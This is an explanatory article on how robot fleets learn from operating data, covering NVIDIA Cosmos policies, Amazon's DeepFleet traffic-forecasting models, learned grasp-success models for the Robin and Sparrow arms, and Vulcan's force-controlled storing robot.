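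A developer who asked for help on NVIDIA's forum, in *How to acheive realistic and usable results from transfer and predict 2.5*, had less success after weeks of generating data for a humanoid that picks things up and puts them down. Only about 70 percent of the Transfer model's output was usable, and training on it brought no noticeable improvement. This is one person's experience, and the developer seems to have used the model as NVIDIA supplied it, while AWS and Config had trained theirs further. Much of the work may therefore be in adapting the model.

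### Why training runs in the cloud and movement on the robot

In the process HKU SPACE describes, a cloud training job starts the processors it needs, runs, saves the finished model and shuts the processors down, so the customer pays nothing between runs. A team can compare 20 versions of the reward side by side in an afternoon without buying processors, most of which would sit idle for the rest of the week. The cloud is also a convenient place to combine records from many arms, which no single arm could store.

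According to 智东西, Elaprolu decides what should stay on the robot by how quickly the robot needs an answer. If an arm moves at one meter per second and a reply from a data center takes 200 milliseconds, the arm travels 20 centimeters before it can react. If the connection fails, no reply comes. An emergency stop should not depend on the learned policy either. Industrial robots normally have a separate safety circuit that can cut power to the motors whatever the policy is doing.

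Some tasks are better suited to a computer in the building, which can serve several robots with less delay than a distant data center and keeps working when the internet connection fails. A small model can also trigger a larger one when it is needed. SiliconANGLE describes a system for locating warehouse equipment in which cameras continuously run a lightweight object-detection program, and a larger model interprets the scene only after the program detects an object.

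The policy that controls the arm must therefore fit on the arm's own computer. According to NVIDIA, the model has to fit into the available memory and produce actions fast enough to keep the robot moving. Distilling the policy into a smaller model helps with both requirements, as does *quantization*, which stores each parameter with less precision. A model with four billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. However, 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantization has to round the parameters heavily, and the policy may lose some of its finer distinctions.

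NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Edge, a model built for this purpose, has four billion parameters and produces 32 actions at a time at a rate of 15 hertz on a computer made for robots, according to AWS's *Cosmos3-Edge, Cosmos3-Nano, and Cosmos3-Super models now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). If the arm carries out 15 actions a second, one batch lasts about two seconds. Working in batches smooths the movement, but a bottle can fall in much less than two seconds, so the arm needs either a new batch before the old one runs out or a faster controller that reacts to the force sensors.

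Cosmos 3 models also do less work on the robot than in training. During training, the model predicts video of what will happen next, and its errors help to correct its parameters. HKU SPACE's *Build a Physical AI model factory with NVIDIA Cosmos 3* explains that on the robot, the model skips the step that turns its prediction into a picture and calculates only the movements.

### Testing the new model before it reaches every arm

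The team first tests the model on records kept out of training. These should include the tall bottle and many older cases, because a model can get better at bottles while getting worse at boxes. Next, in simulation, the arm can attempt the lift thousands of times under different conditions, including some that would be dangerous to stage with people nearby.

Tests in simulation can overstate how well a policy performs. NVIDIA criticizes most existing tests for drawing their scenes from the same visual source as the training data, which means a policy may score well because the rendering looks familiar. The team should use test scenes from a different source and repeat the tests after compressing the model, since the compressed version will control the arm.

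Companies need to test a model on their own work, even when results for it have been published. Telexistence, a Japanese company with robots in convenience stores, wanted to know whether DreamZero, an NVIDIA model with 14 billion parameters, could outperform the models it already used. The company told AWS that it could not answer this from a paper, so it adapted DreamZero to its own robot and shop tasks and measured the model's performance on real and simulated data.

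After simulation, the model runs on a few real arms. AWS advises starting in a controlled environment before full production. In production, the fairest way to compare the new model with the old one is to assign picks to them at random, so that both handle the same mix of goods on the same day.

The comparison needs more picks when the improvement is smaller. If the new model lowered the illustrative fleet's failure rate from 6 percent to 5.5 percent, it would prevent 50,000 failures across 10 million daily picks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the team would need about 34,000 picks with each model. Seven arms could make that many in a day. Testing for longer and in several buildings would still be wise, because a single day's goods may include few awkward bottles, and picks by the same arm tend to have similar problems.

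Testing for rare accidents takes much longer. To be 95 percent confident that the new model breaks fewer than one item in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 picks without a breakage. That would take ten arms three days. A small trial can therefore show that a model drops fewer bottles but miss a new and expensive kind of mistake.

This is a good reason to install the model in steps, perhaps on 10 arms, then 100, then all 1,000. SiliconANGLE describes tools that send a new model to a chosen group of devices, monitor the results and restore the old version if performance gets worse. The team should decide in advance what result would lead it to restore the old version, for example a failure rate above 6.5 percent, since people who have spent months on a model may be inclined to delay withdrawing it.

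In a system design by AWS, robots that have successfully installed the model send back operating metrics, and their performance data goes into cloud storage. Performance can decline even if the model stays the same, perhaps because a manufacturer switches to a smoother plastic for its bottles. Monitoring software can then start another round of training, using recordings the robot arms have already made of the first smoother bottles.

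## Learning to direct traffic from the movements of mobile robots

A mobile robot's records are much simpler than a robotic arm's. They show where the robot was, which way it faced, where it was going and whether it was carrying anything. Amazon has used millions of hours of these records to train DeepFleet, a set of foundation models that predict how the robots on a warehouse floor will move over the next minute. When Amazon announced DeepFleet and its millionth robot in June 2025, it said the technology would cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent.

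### Two robots and one aisle

The warehouse floor can be treated as a grid of cells, each with room for one robot. In this example, an aisle between two rows of pods is one cell wide and five cells long, with open floor at both ends. Robot A has to get from the left end to the right, and robot B from the right end to the left. Each covers one cell per second, so either could get through alone in six seconds. But if both set off at once, after two seconds A is in the second cell from the left and B is in the fourth, and neither can pass. One of them has to back out. If other robots have followed both of them into the aisle, some of those have to back out first, and the jam spreads to the open floor.

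B's trip would take about 12 seconds if it waited outside until A came out. It could also use the next aisle, which adds four cells to the route and takes 10 seconds. The detour is faster, but a planner that only measures B's own distance will never choose it, because the direct route would take six seconds without the wait. The planner also needs an estimate of the delay in the first aisle.

Computer scientists call the general problem *multi-agent path finding*. It quickly becomes harder as robots are added. If each robot has five options at every step (move forward, turn left, turn right, turn around or wait), two robots have 25 combinations of moves and ten have almost 10 million. For 800 robots, the number of combinations has 560 digits. Good algorithms can rule out most of them without checking, but planning every route jointly still took too long for Amazon. According to Amazon Science's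 *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, the company's planner therefore planned each robot's path separately and ignored the interactions between robots.

In *Congestion Prediction for Large Fleets of Mobile Robots*, Yu and Wolf used a neural network to supply the estimate this kind of planner lacked. The network took in where robots had recently lost time and their planned routes, and predicted the delay at every cell for each of the next six 10-second periods. The planner added those delays to the normal travel times. In the aisle example, a predicted delay of six seconds would raise the direct route's expected travel time to 12 seconds, so B would take the detour.

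Yu and Wolf tested the method in simulations of two sortation floors, where robots sort packages by destination. One floor had 810 robots and the other had 850, and the simulations used package data from real sites. The predictions raised throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time, by an average of 4.4 percent. DeepFleet applies much larger models and far more data to the same problem.

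### The training data and the prediction task

Amazon Robotics described the models in *DeepFleet* (2025). The state of each robot at a given moment consists of four items:

s = (p, h, g, ℓ)

Here p is the robot's position, h its heading, g its goal and ℓ its load status (loaded or empty). The models also receive a map that shows what each location is for, such as travel, charging or pod storage.

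The records come from hundreds of thousands of robots on two types of floor. On storage floors, the rows of stored pods restrict where robots can drive. On sortation floors, traffic can build up when many packages are going to the same drop-off point.

A DeepFleet model predicts what robots will do next from their recent states and actions. A robot may move forward by some number of cells, turn, load, unload or wait. The model then treats its prediction as the new situation and predicts the following step, repeating this until it has forecast the next 60 seconds. The log already records what each robot did next, so the data needs no labels.

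Amazon wrote the software that steers the robots, but according to Amazon Science, using it to accurately simulate a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all its available computing time for planning. Small differences also add up. If one robot brakes slightly late, it may reach a crossing second instead of first and delay every robot behind it. For this reason, Yu and Wolf considered it futile to simulate robots' positions more than several seconds ahead. A trained model makes a quick estimate without the detailed simulation.

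Amazon is training models to predict movement partly because it hopes to adapt them later, as developers do with other foundation models, to choose routes and assign jobs to robots.

### Four designs

Amazon Robotics built four designs because it wasn't obvious how much of the floor a model needs as input, or in what form. The designs differed a lot in size and training data. A robot-hour is one hour of records from one robot.

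| Design | Main input | Prediction | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | one robot's surroundings and its last 5 states and actions | the robot's next action | 97 million | about 5 million robot-hours |
| Robot-floor | one robot's last 10 states and actions, plus a snapshot of the whole floor | the robot's next action and state | 840 million | about 700,000 robot-hours |
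| Image-floor | the last 60 seconds of the whole floor, as a series of images | the next state of the floor | 900 million | about 3 million robot-hours |
| Graph-floor | the last 4 seconds of the whole floor, as a network of connected locations | every robot's next action and state | 13 million | about 2 million robot-hours |

The *robot-centric* model takes in the 30 robots, 100 grid locations and 100 objects (such as pods and charging stations) nearest to a given robot. It then calculates a probability for each action that robot could take. If B is about to enter the aisle while A is coming the other way, and robots in the training data usually waited in such situations, "wait" should get a high probability.

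The model does this for every robot on the floor, and a separate program carries out the predicted actions one robot at a time. Each robot reserves the cells it is about to cross, and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. This keeps the forecast physically possible even when the model predicts that two robots will enter the same cell.

The *robot-floor* model adds information about the entire floor. It uses attention, a technique from language models that calculates how much weight to give each part of the input, so a closed lane at the far end of the building can directly affect the prediction for B. In the robot-centric model, the closure affects the prediction only as the forecast advances and the queue grows back toward B.

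The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel. It compresses each block of eight by eight cells into a summary, much as image-recognition software does, and later expands the summaries into a full picture. The model is attractive for its speed, since one step on a grid of 256 by 256 cells takes about 20 milliseconds however many robots there are.

The *graph-floor* model represents the floor as a graph, in which points are locations and links between them are the moves a robot is allowed to make. A one-way aisle therefore has links in only one direction. Information passes from each point to its neighbors and, after several rounds, reaches points farther away. The designers built the layout of the floor into this model, which may be why it works with so few parameters.

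### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the models on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors, which it had kept out of the training data. Each model forecast 60 seconds of movement, and the team compared the forecasts with the robots' actual movements.

One set of error measures uses *dynamic time warping*, which aligns the predicted and actual movements in time as closely as possible before measuring how far apart they are. Therefore, if the model predicts B's route correctly but has B start two seconds late, the position error is small. The team calculated separate errors for position, the robot's state and the timing of loading and unloading.

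The other measure concerns congestion. The share of travel time that robots lose to one another is

d = (T − T₀) / T

where T is their actual travel time and T₀ is the time they would have needed if they could drive through each other. If a group of robots took 100 seconds for trips that would have taken 80 on an empty floor, d is 20 percent. The *congestion delay error* is the difference between the predicted and the actual d, as a percentage of the actual d.

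| Design | Position error (meters) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model did best on everything except timing. If robots actually lost 20 percent of their travel time to congestion, an error of 3.4 percent would put its forecast off by about 0.7 percentage points. That is compatible with its position error of almost nine meters, because a model can predict the wrong order for two robots at a crossing, and so put both in the wrong place, while getting the total delay about right. For a planner that chooses which areas to avoid, the total delay is probably more useful than exact positions.

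The image-floor model's error was larger than the delay it was supposed to predict. In its forecasts, robots sometimes jumped a long way from one second to the next. Amazon Science suspects that the image-processing method was the problem, because it is designed to pick out large features and ignore individual pixels. Here each robot was a single pixel, and an accurate forecast depended on exactly which cell it was in.

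The comparison doesn't show which design is best in principle. Amazon Robotics chose the models' sizes to fit the hardware it had at the time, and *DeepFleet* acknowledges that this makes direct comparison difficult. The robot-centric model also trained on about seven times as much data as the robot-floor model, which could account for some of its lead. The graph-floor model's result is more striking, since it came second on position with less than a sixtieth of the robot-floor model's parameters.

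Another limitation is that the paper compares the four models only with one another, so we can't tell how much better they are than, say, Yu and Wolf's earlier network or a rule that assumes current delays will continue.

### More data and larger models

Amazon Robotics then trained robot-centric and graph-floor models of several sizes. With the same amount of data, the larger models had a lower training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. More data also helped. The graph-floor results followed a regular enough curve for the team to estimate the best combination of model size and data for a given amount of computing. For a training run of 10²² calculations, which would take a few weeks on a small cluster according to the paper, the best combination would be a model of about one billion parameters and 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor activity. That model would be roughly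 80 times as large as the one in the table. The team needed longer training runs to make a similar estimate for the robot-centric models.

Amazon has plenty of data left for training. Amazon Science puts its navigation records at billions of robot-hours, while the robot-centric model used about five million, which a million robots could produce in five hours. Records that add variety, such as those from new floor layouts or the weeks before Christmas, would be more useful than records of another ordinary day on the same floor.

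But lower training loss does not necessarily mean less congestion. *STEAM* (2026) studied learned policies that steer robots directly and found that a larger model doesn't necessarily keep robots from jamming in narrow passages. When a separate procedure detected congestion as the robots moved and adjusted the policy's choices, even a small model succeeded almost every time in the warehouse layout the researchers tested.

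### Predicting traffic and controlling it

DeepFleet's robot-centric model learns by imitation, using the same kind of penalty used to train a robotic arm to copy demonstrations. The demonstrations come from Amazon's existing traffic software. If that software regularly sends too many robots to one crossing, a good model will predict the jam. To get rid of the jam, another program has to use the forecast to make a different decision.

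Yu and Wolf added predicted delays to a route planner. Such predictions can also help decide which robot should fetch which pod, since the nearest robot may be stuck in a queue. With their predictions, Yu and Wolf estimated travel times 30 to 40 percent more accurately than Amazon's production methods did, but they left the effect on task assignment to later research.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If 50 robots receive the same warning about one aisle and all switch to the next, the second aisle jams instead. The system therefore has to update its forecast as robots change their routes. DeepFleet's models also learned from records of robots following the old traffic rules. The more a new planner changes the traffic, the less those records resemble what the models have to predict, so Amazon would need to keep retraining them on new records.

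A model can also learn to control traffic by trial and error. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a system from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic. A neural network decides which robots should have priority, such as whether A or B goes first in the aisle example, and a conventional planning algorithm then works out their moves. The network trained in simulation, where it was rewarded for higher throughput, so it could learn better decisions than those in any log. In simulated warehouses it had not trained on, the system delivered about 25 percent more packages per robot than other methods. It is still far from use in a real warehouse.

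Some of Amazon's research on traffic control calculates routes without using past records. *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (Khan and Durham, 2026) treats the robots as material that has to flow from one set of cells to another. Its method first calculates an approximate answer, in which a robot can be partly in one aisle and partly in another. It uses this answer to identify the routes that are likely to be useful, discards most of the others, and solves the smaller problem exactly. On large problems, it removed about 60 to 80 percent of the possible moves, and the resulting routes were less than 10 percent worse than the best ones.

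The method assumes that any robot can go to any target. That suits empty robots on their way to collect pods, but a robot carrying a pod has to take it to a particular workstation. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, November 2026) presented the approach as a way to find near-optimal routes at the scale of a fulfillment center. Amazon is evidently still developing conventional planning alongside DeepFleet. A learned forecast could supply the delays, and a planner could use them to choose the routes.

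### The 10 percent gain

Amazon said in one passage of its June 2025 statement that its DeepFleet model "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10 percent, but in another it described a 10 percent reduction in travel time as if this were already happening. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, called the figure an estimate.

Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that this made the company's robot deployments 10 percent more efficient. But at the end of the same article, the plan is to use the models first to predict congestion and only in the longer term to assign tasks. Perhaps an early version was already giving forecasts to the existing planners. *DeepFleet* doesn't resolve this, because it contains no deployment test or 10 percent figure and describes warehouse applications as future work.

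Amazon has not said what it compared DeepFleet with, how many sites were involved or how long the comparison lasted. If the baseline was a planner that ignores other robots, Yu and Wolf's much simpler network might have achieved part of the gain. A further 10 percent would be more impressive if the older planner already used congestion forecasts.

The size of the gain also depends on how much time robots were already losing to congestion. If congestion took up 20 of every 100 seconds of travel, DeepFleet would have to eliminate half of it to save 10 seconds. If congestion took up only 10 seconds, DeepFleet would have to eliminate all of it, which isn't plausible on a busy floor. Some of the saving could instead come from shorter trips, if the system picks robots closer to the pods they need to fetch. Amazon could make the claim much easier to judge by publishing the share of travel time lost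 to congestion before and after DeepFleet.

Even if the 10 percent cut in travel time is real, it would increase orders by less than 10 percent. Suppose a robot's round trip takes 100 seconds, 60 driving and 40 waiting or at a workstation. The cut would reduce driving to 54 seconds, so the robot could make about 6 percent more trips. If the employee at the workstation is already working at full speed, the robots will just wait longer in the queue, although Amazon might manage with fewer of them.

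A later AWS page on e-commerce repeats that DeepFleet cuts travel time by 10 percent and names Hercules and Pegasus among the robots it coordinates. In October 2025, Greenawalt listed DeepFleet among Amazon's recent advances without giving a new result. Amazon had said that the system would keep improving as it learned from more data, so a new measurement would probably have produced a different number. The 10 percent is best treated as a company estimate. There is much stronger evidence that DeepFleet can predict traffic than that it has reduced traffic.

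### What position records leave out

DeepFleet is still the clearest case of Amazon learning from its mobile robots, which make up nearly all of the fleet. Unlike many robot-learning projects, it needs data from a large fleet, because a traffic jam involves many robots at once. The robots that produce the data are the same types as those that could benefit, so lessons about crowded crossings don't have to transfer to a different kind of machine.

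The same records contain nothing about grasping. When a robot lifts the pod that holds the shampoo, its load status changes from empty to loaded, as it would if the pod held only books.

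## Learning to pick up packages from recorded attempts

A Robin arm records a picture of a pile, the grip it tried, and whether the package reached its destination. A mobile robot can't produce this kind of record. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amazon trained a model on nearly 395,000 of these attempts and tested it against hand-written rules on working arms. It is the best-documented case of an Amazon robot improving through its own operating data.

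### From image to movement

Suppose a conveyor brings Robin a large flat box, a padded envelope lying across one end of the box, and a tall, narrow carton standing against the conveyor's side wall. The belt stops, and the cameras record a color image and a depth image, which gives the distance to each visible point.

A neural network divides the image into segments, one for each package it detects, and classifies each package's material, such as a rigid box or a soft bag. The software then generates candidate grips, each with a point on a package, an angle for the tool and a choice of which suction cups to switch on. Robin controls its eight cups separately, so in principle there are 255 combinations for a single point and angle.

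For each candidate, the software calculates features, which are numbers describing the grip and its surroundings. Li and colleagues list four as particularly useful: the package's height, how flat its surface is, how many cups would be active, and how squarely they would meet the surface. A flat surface probably gives a better seal, while a tall package may pull sideways on the cups as the arm moves. Other features describe how many packages are nearby and which ones lie on top of others. The features don't include weight because the cameras can't measure it, so a carton of books may look the same as a carton of pillows.

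A trained model uses the features to estimate the probability that the grip will succeed. The software ranks the packages by the best grip on each, then ranks the grips within each package. Checking whether the arm can reach a grip without hitting anything takes time, so Robin checks the grips in that order and carries out the first one that passes. It then takes a new image and starts again.

In an invented example, the estimates are 0.93 for the envelope, 0.81 for the carton and 0.72 for the partly covered box, so Robin lifts the envelope. This fully exposes the box, and its estimate might rise to 0.97 in the next image. Removing the box then leaves more room around the carton. The system never plans more than one pick ahead, but taking the easiest package first often makes the others easier to pick up.

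### Estimating the chance of success

Each training example pairs the features of one past grip, φᵢ, with its outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 if the arm transferred the package and 0 if it failed. The model's estimate is p̂ᵢ = f(φᵢ; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Li and colleagues do not print the formula for the penalty, but the standard one for a yes-or-no outcome is the logistic loss:

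L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

Only the first term counts for a successful grip, and only the second for a failed one. If the model estimates a 0.9 probability of success, the penalty is 0.11 when the grip holds and 2.30 when the arm drops the package, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

The model is a large collection of small decision trees. Each tree sorts a grip by six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether more than three cups would touch the package, and then slightly raises or lowers the grip's score. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining errors. The version in the main production test averaged five such models, each with 799 to 2,236 trees. Trees are quick to evaluate, which matters when there are many candidate grips, and engineers can trace a bad estimate to particular features.

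A model that predicted success for every grip would be right 94 percent of the time but useless for ranking grips. Li and colleagues therefore measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On grips near the center of the package, the trees scored 0.755. A neural network that used only a color image of the area around the package scored 0.570, probably because it had so little information about the grip.

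Because failures are rare, Amazon also deliberately included more of them in the training data, where they made up 15 percent of the examples, compared with about 6 percent of the picks in the test data. This roughly triples the odds of failure that the model learns. Unless engineers correct for this, a grip that holds 94 percent of the time will be estimated to hold about 84 percent of the time. The ranking of grips should stay the same, because all the estimates shift in the same direction, but the raw estimates don't reflect Robin's actual success rate.

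### Why hand-written rules fail in a pile

In the example, a "largest first" rule would send Robin to the flat box. The envelope on top might slide off, or be lifted with the box and end up on the same mobile robot. The rule sounds sensible because a large package has room for more cups, and removing it uncovers the rest.

The "highest first" rule depends on the top of the pile being easy to reach. Here the carton has the highest surface, but it may have room for only two suction cups, stands next to a wall and could tip over. The rule also gives no way to choose between packages that lie flat on the belt.

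The best hand-written rule took uncovered packages first and used height to break ties. But nothing covers either the envelope or the carton, so Robin would still start with the carton. The rule also depends on the vision system correctly detecting which package lies on top, and it doesn't distinguish a good grip on a package from a bad one. Engineers had to add rules for that, such as preferring grips near the center and grips with more active cups.

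They could keep adding exceptions for walls, crumpled surfaces and narrow cartons, but the exceptions would soon conflict. The learned model uses height as only one of many features, so it can give the carton a low estimate despite its height.

### The production test

Amazon compared six methods on its working Robin arms:

| Order of packages | Position of grips | Picks | Failed picks | Success rate |
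|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncovered first, then by height | near the center | 1,158,353 | 89,378 | 92.28% |
| by height | near the center | 1,157,739 | 89,866 | 92.24% |
| uncovered first, then by height | anywhere on the package | 1,158,479 | 109,193 | 90.57% |
| uncovered first, then by learned estimate | near the center | 1,156,697 | 83,535 | 92.78% |
| by learned estimate | near the center | 1,160,005 | 72,789 | 93.73% |
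| by learned estimate | anywhere on the package | 1,157,342 | 79,820 | 93.10% |

The best learned method succeeded 1.45 percentage points more often than the best hand-written one. That looks small because most picks succeed under either method. The failure rate fell from 7.72 to 6.27 percent, and

(7.72 − 6.27) / 7.72 ≈ 0.19

so the arms failed about 19 percent less often. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, put Robin's volume at up to 6 million packages a day. Over 6 million picks, the difference would amount to roughly 86,000 fewer failures.

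Using the learned estimate only to break ties produced about a third of the gain. The rule of picking uncovered packages first apparently limited the model's performance, perhaps because a large box with one covered corner can be easier to lift than a crumpled bag on top of the pile.

Chance can't explain the main result. With this many picks, random variation would rarely change the difference by more than 0.07 percentage points, although picks by the same arm are not fully independent. It matters more whether the methods faced similar packages, and Li and colleagues say only that each method received a small percentage of the fleet's picks. But all six groups are within about 1,900 picks of the average size, which is the variation to expect if a program assigned each pick at random with equal chances. The groups would probably have differed more if Amazon had given each method its own arms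 or buildings.

Assigning picks one by one can make the learned method look better than it would if it had to clear the whole pile itself. If it takes the envelope and leaves the awkward carton, the next pick probably goes to the fleet's standard method, which then has to deal with the carton. Some of the advantage is real, because taking the easy packages first also frees up space. Amazon could separate the two effects by assigning whole piles to each method and counting the failures until each pile is cleared.

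In an analysis of about 180,000 picks, the success rate rose from 95.02 to 96.20 percent, or 24 percent fewer failures, when the learned estimate broke ties and chose the grip on each package. (The paper prints 87,700 successes for the learned method, but its totals and success rate fit 86,700.) The paper also reports a 98 percent success rate for more than 200 million picks by this method in production. It doesn't explain why the three sets of figures differ so much. They may count failures differently or cover different sites, so the comparisons within each test are more reliable than any one figure for how often Robin succeeds.

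### Grips the arm never tried

The main weakness of Robin's records, one common to logs of past work, is that they show the outcome only of the grips the arm tried. Robin can't go back and test another grip, because the pile has changed.

The hand-written rules made the gap worse by placing grips as close to the center as possible, which left few off-center grips in the records. Robin needs off-center grips when a wall or another package blocks the center. A model trained on the old records will still produce an estimate for an edge grip, but the estimate will be based on little evidence.

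If the estimate for an edge grip is too high, Robin will choose the grip, drop the package and record the failure, and the next round of training can correct the model. If the estimate is too low, Robin will keep choosing other grips and never record evidence of the error, so collecting millions more picks with the same policy won't necessarily help.

The most direct remedy is to try some grips at random. Amazon replaced about 41,000 of its training examples with picks at random positions, with some preference for the center. The AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.848 on off-center grips and hardly changed on center grips, from 0.755 to 0.758. But under the best hand-written rule in the production test, allowing random grips anywhere on the package raised the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. At that rate, 41,000 random picks would cause about 700 extra failures, very few for a fleet that handles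 millions of packages a day.

Random picks can also help engineers evaluate a new ranking method before any arm uses it. They keep only the records in which the random pick matches the new method's choice, then calculate how often those picks succeeded. If each pile offered 20 equally likely grips, about 2,000 of the 41,000 records would match, which is enough for a rough estimate but too few to detect a gain of one or two percentage points.

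Another remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty by training several models on slightly different samples of the data and comparing their estimates. The models will mostly agree about a center grip, but for an edge grip one might estimate 0.95 and another 0.70, a sign that the records contain little information about such grips. Li and colleagues found in informal checks that groups of models captured uncertainty very well and could make the predictions more cautious. But if Robin avoids every uncertain grip, it never collects the records that would show whether those grips work. A sensible policy would avoid most of them and occasionally try one on a package that is hard to damage.

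Even with these remedies, the learned method did worse in production when grips could be anywhere on the package (93.10 percent success) than when they stayed near the center (93.73 percent). A larger choice of grips shouldn't hurt if the estimates are accurate and the center grips remain available. Either the model overrated some off-center grips, or the random selection often left out good ones near the center.

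Li and colleagues traced a sizable share of the model's mistakes to hardware problems, such as a worn suction cup. Choosing a different grip won't fix these failures, because their causes are missing from the model's features. The researchers planned to use the model to detect the faults. If one arm keeps dropping packages that the model rated as easy, a technician should probably check its suction cups.

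### From packages to loose products

Sparrow has a harder job than Robin because it handles products before anyone has packed them. Fortune (2024) reported that it can handle 200 million different products, so a model for such an arm will constantly encounter products that were not in its training data.

*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) extends Robin's approach to an Amazon arm that picks loose products with several suction cups. The paper does not name the arm, although Sparrow fits the description. As with Robin, other software proposes the grips and the model estimates each one's chance of success, but this model works mainly from images instead of features designed by engineers.

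The model learns in two stages. It first trains on 343,000 sets of images from working robot arms, each with color, depth and the outlines of the products. The training program hides parts of the images, and the model has to fill them in. To fill in the hidden half of a bottle, it has to learn how products usually look and overlap. In the second stage, it trains on 275,000 picks with known outcomes.

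| Model | AUC on loose products |
|---|---|
| decision trees with features designed by engineers | 0.866 |
| image model without the first stage | 0.804 |
| image model, first stage on general images only | 0.844 |
| the same, plus 3,400 sets of Amazon's images | 0.879 |
| the same, plus all 343,000 sets | 0.906 |

In 2023, the engineers' features clearly beat a neural network. Two years later the image model did better, but only after training on pictures from Amazon's own arms. This is good evidence that operating data is valuable, but weaker evidence that a company needs an enormous fleet, because the first 1 percent of Amazon's images produced more than half of the improvement over general images. A company with a few arms could soon collect that many, about 3,400 sets. Matching the 275,000 labeled picks that all these versions used would take much longer.

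The approach also worked on packages, where it scored 0.883 against 0.865 for the decision trees. When the first stage used images of loose products instead of packages, the score was 0.874, so some of what the model learned from shampoo bottles and toys helped with boxes and envelopes.

Untried grips are also a problem when robots pick loose products. A model trained only on ordinary picks scored 0.859 on randomly chosen picks, many of them on partly hidden products. Adding about 8,500 random picks to its training raised the score to 0.881.

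Wang and colleagues then used the model for about 17,000 picks on real robot arms. They estimated that over a week it could reduce "mispicks" by 38 percent and "amnesty", probably Amazon's term for dropped items, by 41 percent. Cases of lifting more than one item would fall by only 2 percent. It is hard to say how much of this could be chance without the number of failures of each type.

Some types of failure cost more than others. The arm can retry a product that stayed in the container, but a person may have to retrieve one from the floor, and a broken one needs replacing. Training a model on a single yes-or-no outcome ignores these differences. A more useful model would estimate the probability of each type of failure, so that the arm could use the grip with the lowest expected cost.

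Images also take longer to process. On one graphics processor, the model took 0.69 seconds to score 128 candidate grips using three types of image, and 0.2 seconds using only one type. Higher resolution made it much slower without improving its accuracy.

Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow now uses foundation models, Huxiu reported. That would go further than the work of Wang and colleagues, who trained their model in two stages, as developers of foundation models do, but tested it on only one task. Some of Sparrow's newer technology comes from Covariant, a startup that developed AI to control robots. Weise reports in *The Robots Fueling Amazon’s Automation* that Amazon paid $400 million to hire Covariant's founding team and license its technology. An Amazon executive told Weise that the team had already improved Sparrow's vision models, which help the arm identify what is in a bin,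 choose an item and decide where to put it in another bin.

Neither statement included a success rate, so the size of the improvement on Sparrow is unknown. A test like Robin's, with the old and new models sharing the same stream of products, would measure it. Weise also linked these systems to Amazon's experiments with two new types of arm, Starling and the since-withdrawn Blue Jay.

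## Learning to handle goods on crowded shelves

Robin and Sparrow lift things upward, so gravity helps keep the neighboring goods in place. Vulcan has to reach sideways into the compartments of a pod, where pulling out a bottle can drag a book along. Amazon built one version of Vulcan to store goods and another to retrieve them, and tested both in working warehouses. The storing robot succeeded in 86 percent of the attempts its developers analyzed and was almost as fast as an employee. The picking robot succeeded in 91 percent of its attempts, but it retrieved only 71.5 percent of the items requested from it.

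### Why the robot has to touch the goods

The compartments are about a foot (30 centimeters) square and hold up to 10 items on average, according to Amazon. They have fabric walls, a lip along the bottom, and elastic bands across the front that stop goods from falling out while a mobile robot carries the pod.

Suppose a compartment 30 centimeters wide holds items with a combined width of 22 centimeters, leaving 8 centimeters of space split into gaps of 3, 3 and 2. An employee can add a box 6 centimeters wide by pushing the other items together with one hand and sliding the box in with the other. A robot that avoided all contact with the items could not add the box.

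Most industrial arms can't push goods around safely. On Amazon's news site, Aaron Parness, the company's director of robotics AI, called the typical robot "numb and dumb". When it hits something unexpected, it either makes an emergency stop or smashes through, often without detecting the contact. Fortune (2025) reported that this was why the pods' soft fabric had long been a problem for robots.

Vulcan's force sensors measure how hard its tools are pushing and twisting, so the control software can target a set force instead of a set position. If an ordinary arm is programmed to move 8 centimeters and a rigid box blocks it after 6, it may press harder and harder to finish the movement. An arm under force control stops advancing when the resistance reaches the set force, and the distance it has covered shows how much room there is.

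### How the robot stores an item

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the storing robot. An employee first checks each product for damage and decides whether the robot can handle it. A bottle of shampoo would go to a colleague, because the robot doesn't accept liquids. A conveyor takes the accepted products to one of three robots, each with a 32-slot rack. With up to 32 products to choose from, the robot is more likely to have one that fits a given gap.

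When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it. Trained models detect the compartments, the goods and the bands, and estimate the depth of each compartment as if the bands weren't there. The software then selects a product, a compartment and a movement. If the robot has to make room, the rest goes as follows:

1. A small arm turns the product so that it will fit.
2. The gripper takes it between two paddles, each with a built-in conveyor belt.
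3. A separate robot hooks the elastic bands and pulls them aside.
4. The gripper extends a thin aluminum plank into the compartment and pushes the goods to one side.
5. The software compares the space it has made with the width of the product. If there is enough room, the belts feed the product in. If not, the gripper keeps it and sends it back to the rack.

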